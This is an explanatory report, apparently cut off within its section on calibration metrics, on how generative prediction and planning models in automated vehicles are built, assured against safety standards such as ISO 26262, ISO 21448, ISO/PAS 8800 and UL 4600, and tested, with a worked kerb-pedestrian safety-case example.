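# Safety Assurance of Generative Models in Automated Driving

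## How generative models are used in automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision while it is active. The best-known examples are robotaxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Such vehicles now use generative models for part of their work. A generative model learns a probability distribution from data and can draw new samples from it, as an image generator does with pictures. In a car, the samples are mostly paths, such as the positions a cyclist might occupy over the next few seconds or the line the car itself might take.

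Whether a system counts as an automated driving system (ADS) depends on how much work it leaves to a human. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the Level 0 to Level 5 scale of the engineering society SAE. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies the term ADS only to Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its limited domain, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Level 2 systems are classed as driver assistance. They can steer, brake and accelerate at once, but the human must remain fully engaged throughout. Millions of vehicles already have one, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite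 its name, as a driver-assistance system that the company is trying to turn into full autonomy. The distinction matters for evidence because a good record at Level 2 reflects the attention of the human driver as well as the performance of the system.

The "limited domain" is called the operational design domain (ODD). It consists of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features among the possible restrictions. Any claim that an ADS is safe applies to a particular ODD, so evidence from dry city streets in Arizona does little to show that the system is safe in snow.

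Engineers usually divide the driving task into a chain of steps. In *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Winter, Vivekanandan et al., 2025), perception turns raw sensor data into a more abstract description of the scene, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning computes a path for the vehicle, and control turns that path into movement of the steering, brakes and motor. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides by Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, describes the software's job as answering four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Generative models were first used mainly for the last two questions, which correspond to prediction and planning.

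Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a kerb as a car approaches, and that in 1 of 100 such scenes the pedestrian steps out (an illustrative figure, not taken from a dataset). The perception system detects a person standing still two metres from the lane. The simplest predictor assumes constant velocity, so it predicts that the person will stay there. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the useful range of such physics-based methods at about one second, compared with the three to six seconds over which learned models typically predict. A network trained to output a single path with the smallest average squared error does hardly better at the kerb, because its best answer is the mean of all the outcomes. If stepping out means moving three metres, the network predicts a drift of three centimetres, which matches neither outcome.

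A generative model avoids the averaging by representing the whole distribution, p(future paths | observed scene). The observed scene contains the recent positions and speeds of nearby road users, and usually a map, the state of the traffic lights and other context. The future paths are their positions at each coming time step. In the kerb example, a correct model would produce a path that stays on the pavement 99 times in 100 and a path into the road once.

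### How the models produce a path

A conditional variational autoencoder separates the type of behaviour from the exact path. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, built one for pedestrians and vehicles. It has a hidden variable z with 25 possible values, each of which comes to stand for some high-level behaviour during training. The probability of a future y given the observations x is then

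p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x),

where the sum runs over the 25 values of z. To produce a path, the software encodes the road user's history, its neighbours and a local map as a vector, draws a value of z from p(z | x), and passes both to a decoder. The decoder does not output positions directly. At each time step it gives a Gaussian distribution over control actions, for instance acceleration and steering rate, and a simple motion model converts the actions into positions, so that a predicted car cannot slide sideways. During training an additional encoder receives the true future as well and infers which z fits it. In the kerb scene, a good model of this kind would place about 0.01 of the weight in p(z | x) on values of z that lead into the road.

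An autoregressive model builds the path one step at a time, as a language model builds a sentence. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, a Waymo paper that is now history but remains the clearest example, cut movement into half-second steps and gave each step a token from a vocabulary of 169: 13 possible values along one axis times 13 along the other. A zero token means that the road user repeats its previous displacement, which keeps the vocabulary small because speeds change smoothly. Eight seconds of driving take 16 steps. If S is the scene and A₁ the set of tokens for all modelled road users at the first step, the model multiplies conditional probabilities:

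p(A₁, …, A₁₆ | S) = p(A₁ | S) · p(A₂ | A₁, S) · … · p(A₁₆ | A₁, …, A₁₅, S).

Within a single step, the network chooses each road user's token independently, but each choice depends on what all the road users did in earlier steps. Seff and colleagues justify the independence within a step on the grounds that an unimpaired driver needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. One pass through the 16 steps is called a rollout. For their benchmark entry, they drew 512 rollouts from each of up to eight separately trained copies of the network, then clustered the results into the six representative futures the benchmark asks for, each with a probability.

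Diffusion models generate paths by removing noise. Developers add random noise of varying strength to a recorded set of paths and train a network, the denoiser, to recover the original. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, minimises the expected value of ‖D(x + ε; c, σ) − x‖², where x is the true set of paths, ε the noise, σ its strength, c the encoded scene and D the denoiser. To generate paths, the software draws pure noise for all road users together and refines it over 32 sampling steps, each of which moves the paths slightly towards the denoiser's estimate of plausible paths for that scene. Different starting noise produces different futures. The software can also guide the samples towards paths with a wanted property, without retraining the network, by adding the gradient of a cost function, such as a penalty for collisions, at every step. Guided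 samples come from the learned distribution multiplied by this preference, so their frequencies no longer estimate how often anything happens on the road.

With any of these models, the software works from a finite batch of samples, which may not include a rare event. Suppose a model correctly gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 1 in 100 chance of stepping into the road. A batch of 32 independent samples has about a 72% chance of containing no step-out (0.99 to the power 32). With 512 samples that chance falls below 1%, and on average five of the paths enter the road. The clustering rule then determines whether a step-out is among the six representative futures. The planner may therefore never receive the step-out, even though the model gave it the right probability.

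### Predicting, planning and simulating

The same mathematics is used for three purposes, and each needs different evidence. The oldest use is in the prediction module, the part of an ADS that estimates what other road users may do. A model can predict each road user separately, which researchers call marginal prediction, or predict all of them together as one joint future. The choice matters because separate predictions can each be plausible but impossible in combination. When Seff and colleagues removed the interaction between road users from their model, the collision rate between predicted paths rose by 38%, from 0.029 to 0.040. One of their figures shows a turning vehicle driving through a crossing pedestrian.

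Joint models can also predict what other road users would do if the car took a given path, but these predictions can be badly wrong. Seff and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that has stopped behind another car. In recorded traffic, when the rear car moves forward, the front car has nearly always moved too. A model that receives the rear car's whole future at once can learn this correlation and predict that the front car will drive off whenever the automated vehicle plans to advance. A plan that ends in a rear-end collision then looks safe. Their own model avoids this error by letting each step depend only on earlier steps, though they don't claim that it captures causes in general. The flawed version scored better on the benchmark. Its soft mAP, a measure of accuracy, rose 8.2% over the marginal prediction, compared with 3.7% for the version that uses only earlier steps. In another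 of their examples, the model's most probable path for a pedestrian crosses the road, but when the software fixes the vehicle's turn in advance, the pedestrian yields in the most probable prediction.

In planning, the generative model proposes the vehicle's own path. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, use one diffusion model to plan the automated vehicle's path and predict those of its nearest neighbours jointly. A conventional controller then follows the planned path. They argue that human driving is too varied for ordinary imitation, that learned planners give no safety guarantee, and that many teams therefore correct the output with hand-written rules. On nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real driving, their model without such corrections matched or beat the rule-based planners in closed-loop tests, in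 which the system's actions change what happens next. Adding an existing post-processing module raised the score further, which suggests that the rules still contributed something the network had not learned.

These are research results, still far from use in vehicles. *MOJITO* (2026) points out that most diffusion planners take a clean vector description of lanes and road users as input and cannot process sensor data directly. *ConsistencyPlanner* (2026) identifies computation speed as a significant limit, since a car needs its plan with very little delay. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers had evaluated the leading methods on replayed data or in Python simulators, not inside production driving software under real-time constraints.

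In simulation, generative models produce the traffic, or even the camera images, in which engineers test the car. Many of these simulators are world models, which generate how a scene or its sensor data develops in response to actions. Guidance lets testers steer the samples toward events they want to study. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb in one of every 100 scenes on average, a tester can make it happen in every scene to see how the planner handles it. The frequency of step-outs in the simulation then reflects the tester's choice, so any estimate of risk must use the true frequency from another source.

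One network can do more than one of these jobs. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a single pretrained traffic model both as a planner and as a generator of dangerous scenarios. It reports that the scenarios exposed failures that the standard benchmark had not revealed in independently built planners. The planners' independence matters because a planner and a generator made from the same network might share a gap. For example, a model that never learned that pedestrians step off kerbs will not plan for it and, without guidance, will not generate it as a test.

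### A deployed design

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) is the fullest public account of generative models in a working robotaxi service. It is the company's own description and contains few measurements, but it shows how the parts of the system fit together. The central part is the Waymo Foundation Model, a large network with two encoders and a decoder.

The fast route is the sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their attributes, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry information a label would lose. The slow route is a driving vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. It supplies general knowledge about scenes that rarely appear in driving data. Waymo gives the example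 of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the right decision could be to turn round. In its 2026 post, Waymo adds that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to work alone, so they provide hints rather than steering the vehicle.

The world decoder takes input from both encoders and handles both prediction and planning. It outputs the predicted behaviour of other road users, a high-definition map, candidate paths for the vehicle, and signals that help to validate those paths. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the proposed path.

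The full network is too large to run in a car, so Waymo adapts it into three "teacher" models: one that drives, one that simulates, and one, the Critic, that judges driving quality. It then distils each teacher into a smaller "student", which learns to reproduce the teacher's output with a fraction of the computation. Only the student Driver runs in the vehicle. Waymo states that the student retains the teacher's superior performance, but gives no figures for what it loses. For safety assurance, evidence about a teacher is therefore at best indirect evidence about the network on the road. The student could lose rare behaviour in particular, such as the one step-out in 100, without much change in its average score.

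The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic are all built from one foundation model, which raises the same concern as the two-role diffusion model, on a larger scale. Waymo says that without a good critic, the Driver would be evaluating itself. But because the Critic shares the Driver's foundation model, its independence needs to be demonstrated. The Critic also examines real driving logs, which provide an outside check.

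### End-to-end systems

Developers train an end-to-end driving system as one network, from sensor data to a path or to steering and braking commands. Winter and colleagues add that the network can still contain a module for each sub-task, provided that the whole remains a network. Waymo's research model EMMA, which Vanhoucke presents, is a large model based on Gemini. It receives camera images, along with a command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion as text, and outputs future waypoints. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

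The boundary between end-to-end systems and other designs is less sharp than the public argument implies. Waymo says that its foundation model supports "full end-to-end signal backpropagation during training", which means that training can use an error in the final path to adjust every earlier part of the network. In that respect it resembles an end-to-end system, but it also produces explicit intermediate outputs, such as objects and road elements, which other software can inspect. Waymo objects to "pure" end-to-end designs, which go from pixels to steering without such outputs. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that these systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has not published the tests behind that judgement and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Axios observes that the standards Waymo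 recommends favour a company with its head start, and considers the debate open.

### Why such a component is hard to assure

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For a conventional component, the evidence starts from a specification, such as the distance within which the brakes must stop the car from a given speed on a given surface. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a prediction module, because nobody can list every situation it might meet. Vanhoucke's slides on Waymo include toddlers on the loose, falling skateboarders and a barbecue grill that drops off a truck. Developers instead have a training objective, usually to match recorded driving, but a model that matches recorded driving is not necessarily safe. The same slides show a pre-trained traffic model whose vehicles came too close to a pedestrian and to the car ahead.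 Its developers had to train it further, on preferences between its outputs, before its vehicles yielded and stopped as human drivers would.

The training data therefore determine the model's behaviour. No engineer wrote a rule about kerbs, and a reviewer cannot find the probability of someone stepping out in any line of code. Dai and colleagues call this opacity a significant barrier to formal verification and safety certification, and add that learned predictors generalise poorly to rare situations that the training data hardly cover. Zheng and colleagues warn that planners can also produce poor output in scenes unlike their training data. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that their model has the known limits of imitation, including compounding error, in which a small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation and so to a larger mistake. They found, however, that this did not prevent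 strong forecasts. Retraining on new data, which Waymo describes as a continuous cycle, can fix one behaviour and alter another, so evidence gathered on one deployed version of the software does not automatically apply to the next.

The output is also a distribution, and a single outcome can hardly prove a distribution wrong. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, that fits a model that gave a 1 in 100 chance of stepping out and one that gave 1 in 1,000 equally well. Even if the 1-in-100 model is correct, there is a 37% chance that nobody steps out in 100 such scenes, and the worse model then looks slightly better. Telling the two models apart with any confidence takes several hundred comparable scenes, and somebody has to decide which scenes are comparable.

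## What a safety case must show for a learned component

Even with enough kerb scenes to tell a 1-in-100 model from a 1-in-1,000 model, a developer has to decide how large an error the vehicle can tolerate. This depends on the acceptance criterion, which is the highest level of risk at which a system counts as safe enough. The criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so the decision also depends on an argument that connects it to the output of one network inside the vehicle. Developers set out that argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

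### Three meanings of "safe enough"

Automotive standards generally define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, society's moral concepts determine what is unreasonable (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI*). In practice, engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it to a tolerable level. The definition includes no comparison with human drivers. Koopman (2025), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, paraphrases the definition as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" in the slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*.

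An automated vehicle matches a competent and careful human driver in a particular situation if it avoids a crash that such a driver would have avoided. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes a competent commercial driver as the standard and argues that legal blame is irrelevant. If another car runs a red light and the automated vehicle has time to stop but doesn't, the automated vehicle fails this standard, even though the other driver broke the law.

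A positive risk balance is a net reduction in harm compared with human driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a 2017 report by the German transport ministry's ethics commission, which opposed licensing automated systems unless they were expected to bring at least some reduction in harm. Koopman and Widen's own definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that a computer driver be no less safe than a human one.

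Let f(s) be how often per mile a vehicle meets a situation s, and h(s) the expected harm each time.

- Positive risk balance: Σ f(s)·h(s) for the ADS is lower than the same sum for human drivers, taken over all situations in the ODD.
- Driver parity: h(s) for the ADS is no higher than h(s) for a careful driver, in every situation s.
- Absence of unreasonable risk: f(s)·h(s) for the ADS stays below a limit that society tolerates, for every hazard s that engineers have identified.

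The sum can therefore be good even if one of its terms is bad. The invented figures below give injuries per 100 million miles on the same roads.

| | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| System A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| System B | 88 | 22 | 110 |

System A has a positive risk balance because it injures 30% fewer people than human drivers do, even though it injures 50% more pedestrians. Suppose that 12 of the 30 pedestrians it injured had stepped off a kerb in front of a car that held its speed, when a careful driver would have slowed down. System A would then fail driver parity. A regulator could also call the risk unreasonable, because the 12 injuries share a cause that engineers can identify and fix.

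Suppose System B injures 10% more people than human drivers do, and the extra injuries have no common cause. It fails on risk balance, but there are no grounds for a recall because a recall needs a specific defect. Koopman's example of such a system is a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. A system could also meet driver parity by handling every conflict as well as a careful driver, yet still injure more people per mile if it got into conflicts more often, for instance by stopping in live traffic lanes.

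Koopman and Widen describe an argument for deploying System A, which they associate with Kalra and Groves (2017), that delaying a system even 10% safer than human drivers leads to more deaths. In the example, each 100 million miles driven by humans instead of System A means 30 more injuries. Koopman and Widen answer that the public is unlikely to accept a transfer of risk to pedestrians, and they quote the researcher Noah Goodall's doubts about a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Their answer is partly a forecast of public opinion, which could be wrong. But there is usually another option, which is to improve System A. If its developer fixed the kerb behaviour and prevented all 12 resulting injuries, pedestrian injuries would fall to 18 and total injuries to 58, both lower than for human drivers.

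Koopman therefore requires a system to satisfy all the criteria at once, and also to obey road rules and avoid negligent behaviour. He rejects a single weighted score because it would let a developer trade pedestrians' safety against passengers'. This seems right for a learned component, because a retrained network can easily improve on average while getting worse in one kind of scene.

The row for human drivers is also harder to fill in than it looks. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. Whether to include drunk drivers is a policy decision. The choice of comparison vehicle also matters. If all automated cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not, the automated cars could be safer than average even if their driving software made them less safe than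 the same cars driven by humans. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's 2023 analysis of early users of a driver-assistance feature, whose adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off.

### What the standards require

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes four of the five main documents, and each covers a different part of the problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but not the systems' nominal performance, according to the scope of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition. The standard applies directly if a memory error corrupts the prediction network's weights. It helps little when the network runs as its developers built it but gives a pedestrian a 1 in 1,000 chance of stepping out when the true chance is 1 in 100.

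That error falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification is incomplete or because a component performs too poorly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the supplier Bosch, describes the chain of causes used in the standard. A weakness in a component stays dormant until some condition in the scene triggers it. The component then gives a poor output, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. The paper gives the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, no harm follows.

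Abrecht and colleagues wrote about perception, but the same chain applies to predicting what a pedestrian at the kerb will do. The training data contain few step-outs, so the network underestimates how likely they are. When a pedestrian is about to step out (the trigger), the network can produce a batch of predictions without a step-out (the poor output), and the car then holds its speed (the hazardous behaviour). ISO 21448 also requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks.

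ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. Its committee judged that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk, so developers instead build an assurance argument for their own project. The document guides them through deriving safety requirements for the AI, testing it, managing datasets from safety analysis to maintenance, and re-evaluating the argument during operation, including after retraining. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level, so developers need system-level requirements before they start. Its scope focuses on machine learning in general and not on the details of particular methods, so the team behind a diffusion model has to work out for itself what a safety requirement on a distribution should look like.

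The remaining two documents deal with the safety case for the whole vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation. It includes a clause on choosing risk acceptance criteria, which gives a quantitative risk balance as one example solution, and an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It exempts any ADS already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, and on a plain reading that includes much of what is on the road. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, is an American standard for building and assessing safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists topics a safety case should address, but UL warns that its requirements are necessary and may not be sufficient.

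The two definitions of a safety case require different evidence for a learned component. In ISO/TS 5083, the claim is that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety". In UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the claim is that the system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Evidence of a careful development process supports much of the ISO claim, but the UL claim also needs evidence about how the finished network behaves.

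All four ISO documents are under revision. In October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8, but the 2018 edition is still the published one. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a company blog post, predicted that the new version would be published in 2027. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. A series of full International Standards will replace ISO/PAS 8800. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for ISO 8800-1, on vocabulary and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover machine learning. Work on an ISO report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating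 road vehicle AI safety*, began in June. UL 4600 is still in its third edition.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the definitions in industry standards concentrate on hazards already identified and assume a human is supervising the vehicle. A human driver can improvise in a situation nobody listed, but without a driver, the developer has to account for those situations too. The criticism about supervision does not apply to UL 4600, which assumes operation without it, but no standard can list the hazards that nobody has identified.

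### From the vehicle to the prediction module

Nolte and colleagues give a worked example similar to the kerb scene. An automated vehicle is driving past a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Society requires the vehicle to obey traffic law and pose less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions. The hazard is injury to a vulnerable road user, and the hazardous behaviour is continuing in lane too fast to brake in time. The safety goal is therefore to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Nolte and colleagues find that the vehicle cannot predict pedestrians it cannot see, because its specification does not include hidden areas. The remedies are to represent such areas explicitly, to require the competence "responding to occluded vulnerable road users", and, if the software uses machine learning, to train it on a dataset with labelled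 occluded areas.

Every step is traceable, but the later steps are weaker. A dataset with one labelled occluded area would meet the final requirement, and nothing connects the number of labels to the number of collisions. The safety goal is also absolute, although it was derived from a requirement that compared risks. Nolte and colleagues present the case as a rough illustration and say that breaking system-level safety metrics down into metrics for AI components needs further research.

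Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. From 30 km/h it would stop in about nine metres. To avoid a collision, the car therefore has to slow down before anyone steps out.

Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one pedestrian injury per million passes of this kind. One pedestrian in 100 steps out, and if the car has not slowed, 1 in 10 of those step-outs ends in injury. Assume that a car that has slowed injures nobody. If m is the share of step-outs for which the car has not slowed, then

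1,000,000 × 0.01 × m × 0.1 ≤ 1, so m ≤ 0.001.

The car must already have slowed in 99.9% of the passes in which someone steps out. If the developer assigns half of the permitted misses to the prediction module and the rest to perception, planning and braking, the prediction module may miss 0.05% of these passes. The table shows the resulting part of a safety case.

| Claim | Can it apply to a distribution? | Is it enough for the claim above it? | What could refute it? |
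|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: at most one pedestrian injury per million kerb passes | Yes, as a rate of outcomes | This is the top claim; other situations in the ODD need their own limits | An injury rate clearly above the limit |
| Behaviour: the car has slowed to 30 km/h in 99.9% of passes with a step-out | Yes, as a frequency | Only if the assumed injury rates are right | Driving logs or closed-loop tests with too many fast passes |
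| Planner: it slows the car whenever a predicted path enters the road | It does not need to; it is a fixed rule | Only if such a path arrives in time | One test in which the path arrives and the car does not slow |
| Prediction: a step-out path reaches the planner in 99.95% of passes with a step-out | Yes, over many scenes but not in a single one | Only if all other components stay within the remaining 0.05% | Too many misses among recorded step-outs |
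| Data: the training set contains labelled step-outs of every listed kind | Only as the composition of the dataset | No, since a network can fail to learn from data it has | An audit that finds a kind missing |

The requirement on the prediction module is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the model correctly gives each pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping out, the software must draw 757 independent samples to bring the chance of missing a step-out below 0.05%. It must also forward every sampled path that enters the road, not just six representative futures. If the model wrongly gives a chance of 0.1% instead, the same 757 samples contain no step-out 47% of the time. This tenfold error increases the expected number of injuries from missed predictions almost a thousandfold, from about 0.5 to about 470 per million passes.

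The safety requirement has to cover the model's predictions and the planner's rule together, because even an accurate distribution does not ensure safety. Suppose a planner slows the car only when the predicted chance that a pedestrian will step into the road exceeds 2%. If the true chance is 1% for every pedestrian, a model that predicts this correctly would never make the car slow down. A model that wrongly predicts 5% would slow it every time, which would keep everyone safe but make the journey slow. A good score on a prediction benchmark therefore does not show that the requirement is met.

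Ordinary training does not optimize for this requirement. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard loss functions weight every training example equally, whereas safety engineering defines risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Step-outs make up only 1% of the examples but account for nearly all of the danger. Developers can give them more weight or include them more often. This is a reasonable fix for a detector, but a generative model trained on extra step-outs will overestimate how common they are. The developer then has to correct the probabilities afterwards or justify the overestimate as deliberate caution.

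Refuting the claim about prediction takes far less data than supporting it. In 1,000 recorded step-outs, a module that just met the requirement would miss 0.5 on average and would have about a 1.4% chance of missing three or more, so three misses would be strong evidence against the claim. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 6,000 step-outs without a single miss. At one step-out per 100 kerb scenes, that requires some 600,000 scenes, which must also be independent and representative of the ODD.

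The fragment is also incomplete at the top level, because it covers only pedestrians who stand visibly at a kerb. The full case needs similar branches for parked cars, crossings, cyclists and everything else in the ODD, plus some allowance for situations that nobody listed. Adding branches cannot show that the list is complete, so the argument for unlisted situations has to rest on broad testing, field monitoring and generally cautious driving.

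### Does AI need its own assurance methods?

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that assurance of a learned system must also work on data. Engineers write down their assumptions in conventional software, but in a learned system the assumptions are implicit in the architecture and the training data, and the test data contain the assumptions about where the system may operate. Developers should therefore compare what the vehicle meets in use with what the network learned from, correct any deviations and repeat the process. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs for systems this complex. They also warn that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and so invalidates any earlier proof about the pre-trained version, which is a serious concern for a design like Waymo's, where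 several networks are derived from one foundation model.

Koopman, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, says that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional development process in which each design step has a matching test. In that process, good design gives engineers strong reasons to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Those initial reasons are weaker for a learned component, so the safety argument has to rely more on the tests.

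Nolte and colleagues reply that much of this difficulty comes from open traffic environments, and that a hand-written planner would face the same unlisted situations. They add that finding good safety metrics for a whole vehicle and deriving pass marks for its parts from them are hard for any ADS. They accept that some problems are specific to AI: networks are opaque, small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and somebody has to show that the datasets are sufficient. Abrecht and colleagues similarly say that two of their four groups of safety concerns, the open world and the evaluation of performance, affect any driving component, while the other two, data preparation and the characteristics of neural networks, are specific to deep learning.

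The reply is a position paper with a hypothetical case, so it does not measure how much of the difficulty comes from each side. Ullrich and colleagues offer a direction more than a method, and leave the precise definition of data-driven assurance to future research. Similarity between today's scenes and the training data is also weak evidence of how many pedestrians the car will hit.

The kerb case allows a more direct comparison if an engineer replaces the network with a hand-written rule that gives every pedestrian within two metres of the lane a 1% chance of stepping out. The limit of one injury per million passes and the claims about the car's behaviour and planner would stay the same. The engineer would still have to find out how often people step out. Neither the rule nor the network would account for electric scooters, which Abrecht and colleagues give as an example of a road user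 missing from many datasets. Nolte and colleagues are right about all of this, and their argument can help a team choose the right fix. In their parked-car example, the fault lies in the specification, which needed a requirement to slow down beside parked cars. A team that called it an AI problem might collect thousands more pictures of pedestrians instead of adding that requirement.

The claim about prediction, however, changes completely. With the hand-written rule, a reviewer can calculate from the 1% and the number of samples, without any recorded step-outs, that a step-out path will reach the planner at least 99.95% of the time for any pedestrian the car detects within two metres. The network might give very different probabilities to two pedestrians who look alike to a human, so the developer needs the 6,000 recorded step-outs. The advantage of the network is that the car can tell a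 waiting pedestrian from one about to cross and need not slow down for both, but each retrained release may need its own evidence from those step-outs.

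## How generative predictions are tested

Each recorded kerb scene shows only one outcome, so testers have to score the model's whole distribution of predictions against that outcome. They average the scores over thousands of scenes, which works well for common behaviour. But for an event that happens once in 100 scenes, most of the usual averages are nearly the same whether or not the model predicts it.

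### Distance from the recorded path

Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, one of the main public benchmarks, sets a typical task. The model receives one second of movement and a map, and predicts the positions of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds. Entrants usually submit K = 6 paths for each road user. If ŷₖ(t) is the position at time step t in the k-th predicted path, y(t) the recorded position and T the last step, then

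minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖ŷₖ(T) − y(T)‖.

The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the mean distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest predicted one. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) measures the distance only at the last step. Both score only the closest prediction, so they do not penalise a model for predicting alternatives that did not happen. This is fair, since those alternatives might have happened. But if a model predicts six paths, the other five can be unrealistic without affecting the score. Neither formula includes the probabilities the model assigns to its paths.

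The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the K predicted paths ends close enough to the recorded position. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives two metres as the limit. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, which are wider at later times and narrower for slow road users. For a pedestrian who starts from a standstill, the limits are 1 metre along and 0.5 metres across after three seconds, and 3 and 1.5 metres after eight. If the pedestrian walks 2.9 metres straight ahead into the road and is standing there after eight seconds, a model that predicted they would stay still on the pavement scores a hit at that point. The three-second score records a miss only if the pedestrian had moved more than a metre by then.

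A model can have a low average error and still miss every step-out. For example, a model might always predict that the pedestrian stays at the kerb, and be exactly right in 99 scenes out of 100. If the pedestrian moves three metres at a steady speed in the other scene, the model's minFDE averages 3 cm and its minADE about 1.5 cm. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), which describes one of the leading predictors, reports a minFDE of 71 cm for pedestrians on Waymo's benchmark. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard lay within 8 cm of each other. Even on a test set made up entirely of kerb scenes, missing the step-outs in this example would add only 3 cm to the model's average error, which is less than the spread among those entries.

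### Scoring the probabilities

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability the model gave to what actually happened. For N scenes xₙ with recorded outcomes yₙ,

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ),

and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, as *DD-MDN* (2026) notes, which means that with enough data no distribution scores better than the true one. A model that gives a real event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score. An autoregressive model such as MotionLM yields the likelihood of its tokens directly. Diffusion models provide no exact likelihood, as Winter and colleagues point out, so testers have to approximate it.

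A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Testers sort predictions into groups by their stated probability and compare the average stated probability p in each group with the observed frequency f. The expected calibration error weights each group by its number of predictions n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |f − p|.

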